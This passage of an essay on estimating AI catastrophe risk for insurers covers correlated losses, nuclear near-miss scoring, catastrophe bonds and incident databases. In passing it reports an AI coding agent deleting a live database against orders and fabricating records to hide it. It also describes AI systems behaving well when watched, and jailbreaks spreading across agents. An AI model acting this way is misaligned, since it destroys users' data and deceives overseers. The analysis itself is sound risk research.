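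Growth in use also weakens the evidence from years without losses. If use grows 4.5-fold a year, the first three years provide 1, 4.5 and 20.25 units of exposure, or 25.75 in total, and the fourth year alone adds 91. If no losses occur in the first three years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 11 losses in the fourth, compared with 3.4 when use doubles each year.

Shared models strain the assumption that losses are independent. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* shows why selling more policies does not solve this problem. Suppose a shared failure occurs in a given year with probability q, and the average claim per customer is μ₀ without it and μ₁ with it. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

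q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)².

This limit does not depend on the number of customers. If q is 1%, μ₀ is $1,000 and μ₁ is $101,000, the expected claim per customer is $2,000, and the standard deviation of the average claim stays near $10,000. If the insurer's assets per customer are clearly below $101,000, its yearly chance of ruin is at least about 1%. Both results depend on q, the frequency of the shared failure, which the older records do not supply.

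Two features of the market may reduce this risk. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, each major supplier offers several model families that fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI products keep a backup from another supplier. Backups should help when a model stops working, but they are less useful when it keeps running and gives plausible but wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch. Some weaknesses may also affect all suppliers. Researchers have demonstrated prompts that bypass the safeguards of many models, and malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another, though none had caused a major loss when the paper appeared.

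The accident rate can greatly understate the danger from someone who uses AI to attack, because AI makes it easy to try many times. Suppose three independent safeguards each fail to stop one dangerous action in 100. If the actions are random accidents, one in a million gets past all three. An attacker who can make a million different attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and will do better by learning from each failure.

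The AI system itself could also act as the adversary. An accident record is evidence about future accidents partly because a valve or a wing does not behave differently during an inspection. A system that pursued a harmful goal might behave well when it expected to be watched, and so build up a long loss-free record. It might also hide losses that had already happened. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite orders to make no changes, and invented about 4,000 records to cover this up. A loss record is much harder to correct for missing events if the cause of a loss can also influence whether anyone reports it.

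### What insurers do in the meantime

Many insurers already cover AI losses without having decided to. As of March 2026, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Insurers call this silent coverage, and their premiums do not account for it. Many have responded by adding AI exclusions to existing policies. When they sell AI-specific cover, they usually limit it to tens of millions of dollars and exclude large failures of the companies that supply the models.

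Such an exclusion limits the insurer's loss without requiring an estimate of how often losses occur, but it can be hard to apply. When an agent gives a customer harmful advice, the insurer has to determine whether the underlying model or the customer's software caused the mistake. This may require running the same prompts on the model alone and checking the instructions and data the customer added. If the customer has not kept detailed logs, the insurer may be unable to show that the exclusion applies.

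*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of coverage per company by 2030 if they share data and develop common standards. Its lead author, Trout, has the same commercial interest here as in his study of past insurance. For the largest losses, the paper suggests options beyond ordinary insurance: a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop.

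A catastrophe bond pays investors extra interest unless a specified disaster happens, in which case they lose the money they lent. Some proponents hope that trading in such bonds would reveal how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. Suppose that a one-year bond of $100m pays $6m more than a safe investment. The yearly probability this implies depends on how much compensation investors demand for the risk, which the price alone does not show. The probability would be about 6% if they only wanted to break even, 3% if they demanded twice the expected loss, and 1.2% if they demanded five times the expected loss.

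Investors would also need an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. AI developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that someone must carry out a costly assessment before issuing a bond. Without new information from that assessment, the price would mostly reflect the same proxies that insurers already use. Catastrophe bonds are also expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance. These bonds supply only about 0.5% of coverage in the cyber market.

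The model for a government backstop is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500m of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13bn, and the government covers losses above that. If the same layers applied to a $100bn AI catastrophe, the government would bear about 86% of the loss. A backstop can keep insurance available after a disaster, but it can also encourage carelessness if companies do not pay for the protection. To charge them a fair price, the government would need to estimate the frequency of AI catastrophes, which private insurers cannot calculate.

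Exclusions and low limits will also affect the claims data that could replace the proxies. If an insurer excludes failures of a shared model, those failures produce no claims under its policies. If it caps a policy at $20m, a $2bn loss may appear in its records as $20m. Claims under silent coverage are counted as cyber or professional liability, often without any record that AI was the cause. Insurers could therefore collect years of claims data on AI and still have almost no record of its most severe losses, unless they also record the full size and cause of losses they do not pay.

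## Estimating AI catastrophes from incidents and near misses

Analysts can also estimate the frequency of AI catastrophes from AI's own near misses, events that went partway to a severe loss and then stopped. Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so even a short record may contain several. To estimate a frequency from them, analysts have to judge how close each one came to a severe loss.

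### Adding up the chances

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme of this kind for reactors since 1979. Its analysts give each near miss a probability that it would have become a severe accident. Adding these probabilities and dividing by the time observed gives the estimated rate:

λ̂ = Σ p_i / T.

Suppose a new technology has five near misses in a year, and their probabilities of becoming severe accidents were 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. These add up to 0.05, so the estimate is one severe accident in 20 years. If each probability is ten times too high, the estimate should be one in 200 years.

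If the probabilities are right, near misses are very informative. The standard error of the estimate is roughly the square root of Σ p_i², divided by T, which is about 0.025 here. At the same rate, an analyst who counted only severe accidents would need 77 years of records to get a standard error that small. But this standard error covers only chance variation in which near misses happened, and a tenfold error in the probabilities matters far more.

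### What reactor near misses predicted

American law already required nuclear plants to report failures of safety functions, and the NRC used these reports as its data. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that compliance is almost complete because inspectors work permanently at each plant and penalties are severe. For the first study, covering 1969 to 1979, analysts went through about 19,400 reports, selected 529 for detailed review and kept 169 as near misses. They scored these with event trees, which are diagrams that branch on whether each safety system in turn works or fails, with a probability for each branch.

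*Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) reproduces the scores of the 52 most serious events, which add up to about 1.94. Dividing by 432 reactor-years gives 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, the top of the study's range of 1.7 to 4.5. Three events account for about 85% of the total: the Three Mile Island accident (1, because the core melted), the Browns Ferry fire (0.39) and one other (0.25).

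This range was far too high as a forecast. It implies 7 to 18 severe accidents in the roughly 4,000 American reactor-years since 1981, but there were none. Sattison reports a rate of only 0.16 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, based on the near misses of 1980 and 1981. At that rate, the chance of no severe accident in 4,000 reactor-years is 53%.

Basin and colleagues had warned that the first estimate was not predictive, because plants had since repaired many of the weaknesses that the near misses exposed. Their review was less independent than its title suggests, since their employer had done much of the original study. But their warning was correct, and it applies to any technology whose developers learn from near misses.

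The programme's later figures fit the record better. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) used near misses to estimate about 0.06 core-damage accidents per 1,000 American reactor-years from 1980 onwards, or about one per 17,000 reactor-years. The accident-free record is compatible with this rate, but also with much higher ones. The researchers also found that the rate fell a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. The accident-free decades show that reactors became safer, but don't establish that the improvement was that large. Sattison had cautioned against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, because its selection criteria and models changed repeatedly.

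The total still depends on very few events. In the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), two of the 74 near misses from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk. A mistake in scoring either one could change the total more than dozens of smaller events do.

### Two scores for one fire

The dispute over the 1975 Browns Ferry fire shows how large such a mistake can be. The fire damaged cables that controlled safety equipment. For the core to melt, high-pressure cooling had to fail, and then operators had to be unable either to reduce the pressure or to use low-pressure cooling. The NRC's study and the nuclear industry's safety institute used similar event trees but different probabilities:

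| Failure after the fire | NRC's study | Industry institute |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure cooling | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Reducing the pressure | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Low-pressure cooling | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of core damage | 0.39 | Less than about 0.004 |

The institute's figures give

0.05 × (0.06 + 0.94 × 0.01) = 0.0035,

roughly a hundredth of the NRC's score. None of the three judgements looks absurd on its own, but the differences multiply. Across the whole list, the institute scored all but one of the near misses it reassessed lower than the NRC had. Leaving out Three Mile Island, the NRC's scores add up to about 0.94 and the institute's to at most about 0.03. Basin and colleagues attributed much of the gap to systematic bias in the two groups. The fire happened only once, so nobody could count how often it would have led to core damage.

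### Counting the same danger twice

The institute also objected to adding an actual accident to the probabilities of accidents that did not happen. If a dangerous condition arises ten times, with a 10% chance of melting the core each time, it will cause one melt on average. Scoring every occasion at 0.1 gives the right total of 1, but scoring the melt at 1 and the other nine at 0.1 gives 1.9. Basin and colleagues defended the NRC's approach as an established statistical method. Wheatley and colleagues think that scoring Three Mile Island at 1 overcounts it, because the relief valve that stuck open could have closed.

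Double counting can happen even when no accident has occurred. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its main cooling twice a year and its backup is out of order 1% of the time. A meltdown requires both failures at once, so the true rate is 0.02 meltdowns a year. An analyst could estimate this rate by counting each loss of main cooling as 0.01 of a meltdown, or by counting each backup outage as the chance of losing main cooling during it. Either method gives 0.02 a year, but adding the two gives 0.04, twice the true rate.

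Johnson and Rasmuson (1996) showed in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* that the plain sum overestimates the accident rate, and proposed a Bayesian alternative that also uses the occasions when safety systems worked. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compared the sum with three other estimators, using near misses from 1990 to 1993. The comparison could show how much the estimates differed but not how accurate they were, because nobody knows the true rate for those years.

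Other errors make the estimate too low. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that calculated accident frequencies leave out the dependence between the event that starts an accident and the protections against it. An earthquake, for example, can cut a plant's power and damage its backup generators. The event trees can also omit routes to an accident. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the significant near misses from 2000 to 2010. An analyst therefore can't correct the estimate simply by lowering it.

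### Worse versions of past events

Downward counterfactual analysis is the study of how a past event could have turned out worse. It is broader than near-miss scoring, which concerns the frequency of one defined accident. Lloyd's of London and the modelling company RMS promoted it to insurers in their 2017 report *Reimagining History*. According to PropertyCasualty360, people usually ask after a disaster how the loss could have been prevented, and seldom how it could have been larger. The report treats history as one of many possible outcomes, so a record with few losses may reflect luck. It recommends the method for perils with few recorded losses, such as floods in Thailand, and for secondary effects, such as a tsunami after an earthquake.

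Fukushima Daini, a nuclear plant near the one that melted down in 2011, is a good case for this kind of analysis. The same earthquake hit it and the tsunami flooded it, but one of its four external power lines survived and its operators kept control. Wheatley and colleagues count five core-damage accidents at commercial power reactors worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 3,000. If the last power line had also failed and all four of Daini's reactors had melted down, the rate would have been about one in 1,700.

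The worse version has no probability attached to it. If the chance of losing the line and all four reactors was 25%, the event adds one expected meltdown to the record. But the reactors shared a cause of failure, so either none or all four would have melted down, and insurers with a policy on each reactor would need to know that.

With probabilities added, the analyst can estimate a whole loss curve:

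λ̂(x) = (1/T) · Σ P(event i could have cost more than x),

where the sum includes both disasters and near misses. In the running example, suppose each of the proxy's 12 losses had a 2% chance of exceeding $100bn if circumstances had been slightly different. The frequency of such losses is then 12 × 0.02/40 = 0.006 a year, or once in 167 years, compared with once in 840 on the fitted power law. The fitted curve implies a chance of 0.4% for each loss instead of 2%. Experts would find it hard to tell these two probabilities apart.

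The report says counterfactuals can help insurers that all rely on models built from the same historical data. Counterfactuals add details that a list of losses leaves out, such as the surviving power line. But analysts who consider only worse outcomes will overestimate the risk, so a fair calculation also includes ways past disasters could have been milder.

### AI agents that reached outside systems

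In 2026, AI agents accessed outside computer systems without authorisation while developers were testing or training them. Whether such an incident is a near miss depends on which catastrophe the analyst is estimating. An agent that enters another company's network and stops has completed some of the steps towards a costly outage, but hardly any of the steps towards a pandemic.

The NRC's analysts had a single end point, core damage, and a list of the systems meant to prevent it. For an incident involving an AI agent, the analyst must first list the steps that remained before a catastrophe. The agent might have had to find something valuable, damage it, and continue without intervention until the harm spread to many organisations. The near-miss score is the chance that all of these steps would have happened.

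A downward counterfactual makes an incident worse by changing one detail at a time. For example, the agent might have reached a hospital, acted on a holiday weekend when nobody was watching, or run in a thousand copies. This helps identify what kept the loss small. If it was a safeguard, the developer can test how reliable that safeguard is, but if it was the agent's choice of target, the next agent may choose differently.

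Tests may produce more incidents per run than ordinary use, because testers may switch off safeguards that customers would have or instruct agents to attack practice targets. But testers probably watch agents more closely than many customers do, so a similar incident could last longer in ordinary use.

If one faulty test setup lets agents into four organisations, the analyst should count one event. Scoring it as four near misses at 0.01 each gives the same total as scoring it as one at 0.04, but lowers the apparent standard error from 0.04 to 0.02. That precision is false because all four came from the same mistake.

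The estimate depends heavily on the unit of exposure, as in the comparison with nuclear power. Suppose the five near misses in the invented example came from a million test runs, and customers start a billion runs a year. Scaling by the number of runs raises the estimate from 0.05 catastrophes a year to 50. Even one year without a catastrophe would rule that out. If developers test ten models and sell the same ten, scaling by the number of models leaves the estimate at 0.05. Neither measure suits every failure, because some failures come from the model and others from the way someone sets up a run.

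Developers have the logs needed to score these incidents, but they have reasons to prefer low scores. Insurers usually lack the data, though they have money at stake. In an interview in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the insurance researcher Markus Gesmann agreed that insurers have a problem because they learn about incidents but not about lucky escapes. Hurricanes are an exception, because insurers can recalculate their risk from storm tracks after each near miss. In car insurance, devices that record driving behaviour can also reveal near misses. Logs of AI agents' actions could do the same if developers shared them.

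A regulator or outside evaluator could score the incidents separately from the developer, and both could publish their figures, though it would take a long time to learn whose were right.

An incident involving an AI agent can be rerun, unlike a reactor accident such as the Browns Ferry fire. A developer can restart the agent from the same point a thousand times in a closed simulation and count how often the incident becomes more serious. If it never does, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the chance, at 95% confidence. This limit applies to the real system only if the simulation resembles it and the agent behaves the same way in both, which it may not do if it recognises the simulation as a test.

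### What AI incident databases leave out

Public collections such as the MIT AI Incident Tracker contain more events than any single developer's reports. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to assess how useful such records are for estimating catastrophic risks. The participants' main concern was selective reporting, including by developers who publicise successes and leave out failures.

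The entries often lack detail. They may show that an incident happened but not which tools or capabilities the AI system used. It can be hard to tell how much of the harm AI caused. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically omit AI's role even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources.

These gaps make the databases unreliable for estimating frequency. As with older accident lists, a rise in entries may only reflect better reporting, and nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded because there may be no victim to complain, and Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented.

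Even the NRC uses inspections as well as reports to find near misses. In 2024 it received 165 event reports and classified nine of the events as near misses. It found a tenth near miss, which the plant had not reported, through an inspection. A federal AI incident database, as proposed in 2026, would be most useful for estimating frequencies if it also covered near misses and recorded how much people use each system. By Sattison's criteria, it would need stable rules for what counts as an incident, and companies would need a reason to report despite concerns about trade secrets and repercussions.

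### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

When the record contains too few near misses, analysts can estimate the risk of a catastrophe from the steps that would lead to it. This approach goes back to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. In 2025, Murray and colleagues published a version for AI misuse that multiplies the frequency of attempts by the chance of completing every step and by the resulting harm. Analysts begin with historical data on attacks without AI. Experts then use an AI model's test results to estimate a range for how much the model would change each quantity, and a simulation draws values at random from those ranges.

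As Jackson and colleagues describe, Barrett and colleagues applied this method to cyberattacks. In their models, AI could change the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step, and the harm caused. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and measured AI capabilities with two sets of cybersecurity tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They found that AI increased the risk across attack types. In some scenarios it made attacks more likely to succeed, while in others it let attackers make more attempts or let less skilled people try.

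An invented attack shows how such changes combine. Suppose 50 groups each make two attempts a year, and an attempt must pass five steps with a 30% chance at each. The expected number of successes is

50 × 2 × 0.3^5 = 0.24 a year,

or about one every four years. If AI raises the chance at each step to 40%, the number rises to about one a year. If it also doubles the number of groups and the attempts per group, there are about four a year. The analyst can take the number of groups from past attacks, the success rates from tests, and the harm from cyber losses, so each part can have its own proxy. Errors multiply in the same way as the improvements do.

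Multiplying the steps like this assumes that they are independent. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models make this assumption, and that it is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Suppose half of the attempts use a strong model with a 50% chance at each step, and half use a weak one with a 10% chance. The average is still 30%, but the chance of passing all five steps is

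(0.5^5 + 0.1^5) / 2 = 1.6%,

compared with 0.24% under independence. That is more than six times as high. With ten steps, it would be more than 80 times as high. Splitting a catastrophe into finer steps can therefore make an estimate look more careful while making it much too low.

Measuring the dependence is difficult because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten. Jackson and some colleagues have proposed Bayesian networks, which specify how each quantity depends on others and can include defences. But a yes-or-no quantity that depends on ten other yes-or-no quantities needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't represent feedback, such as defenders changing their methods after an attack and attackers responding.

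### What the workshop could not settle

The workshop's participants also questioned the inputs. Test scores show whether an AI model has a capability, but not how often people will use it or how much harm they will do. Few experts understand both AI and the relevant field, such as biological weapons, so some modellers ask language models to answer as experts would. This costs little, and recent studies have found that the models' answers can correlate strongly with those of human experts. But the models' answers could all be ten times too high and still correlate perfectly with the experts'. Using AI systems to estimate the danger from similar systems is also circular.

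As AI becomes part of ordinary work, attacks carried out without it will be harder to find, and modellers will lose the baseline they use to measure AI's effect. They could run trials comparing how well people perform tasks with and without AI, but these would not show how many people would attempt an attack.

Models usually cover only a few scenarios, so many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk, provided the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high.

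Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several models, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. In weather forecasting, weighting models by their past performance has produced well-calibrated probabilities. Forecasters can do this because they soon learn whether it rained. Researchers have no such outcomes against which to check models of AI catastrophes, so they would have to use judgement to choose the weights.

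The same precaution can prove most helpful in several models, even when their estimates of the yearly damage differ widely. In the invented attack, a safeguard that halves the chance of one step halves the number of successes, whether that number starts at 0.24 or 4. A developer can therefore compare two safeguards without knowing how often attacks succeed, provided each safeguard's effect does not depend on the attacker's skill.

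Jackson and colleagues also suggest validating parts of a model when nobody can validate the whole. Near misses could help with this. In the invented attack, if the steps are independent, about 8 attempts would pass the third step in three years. With the mixture of strong and weak AI models, about 19 would. If an incident database contained 19 such attempts, the assumption of independence would be hard to defend. A count of 8 would be less informative, because another 11 might have gone unreported.
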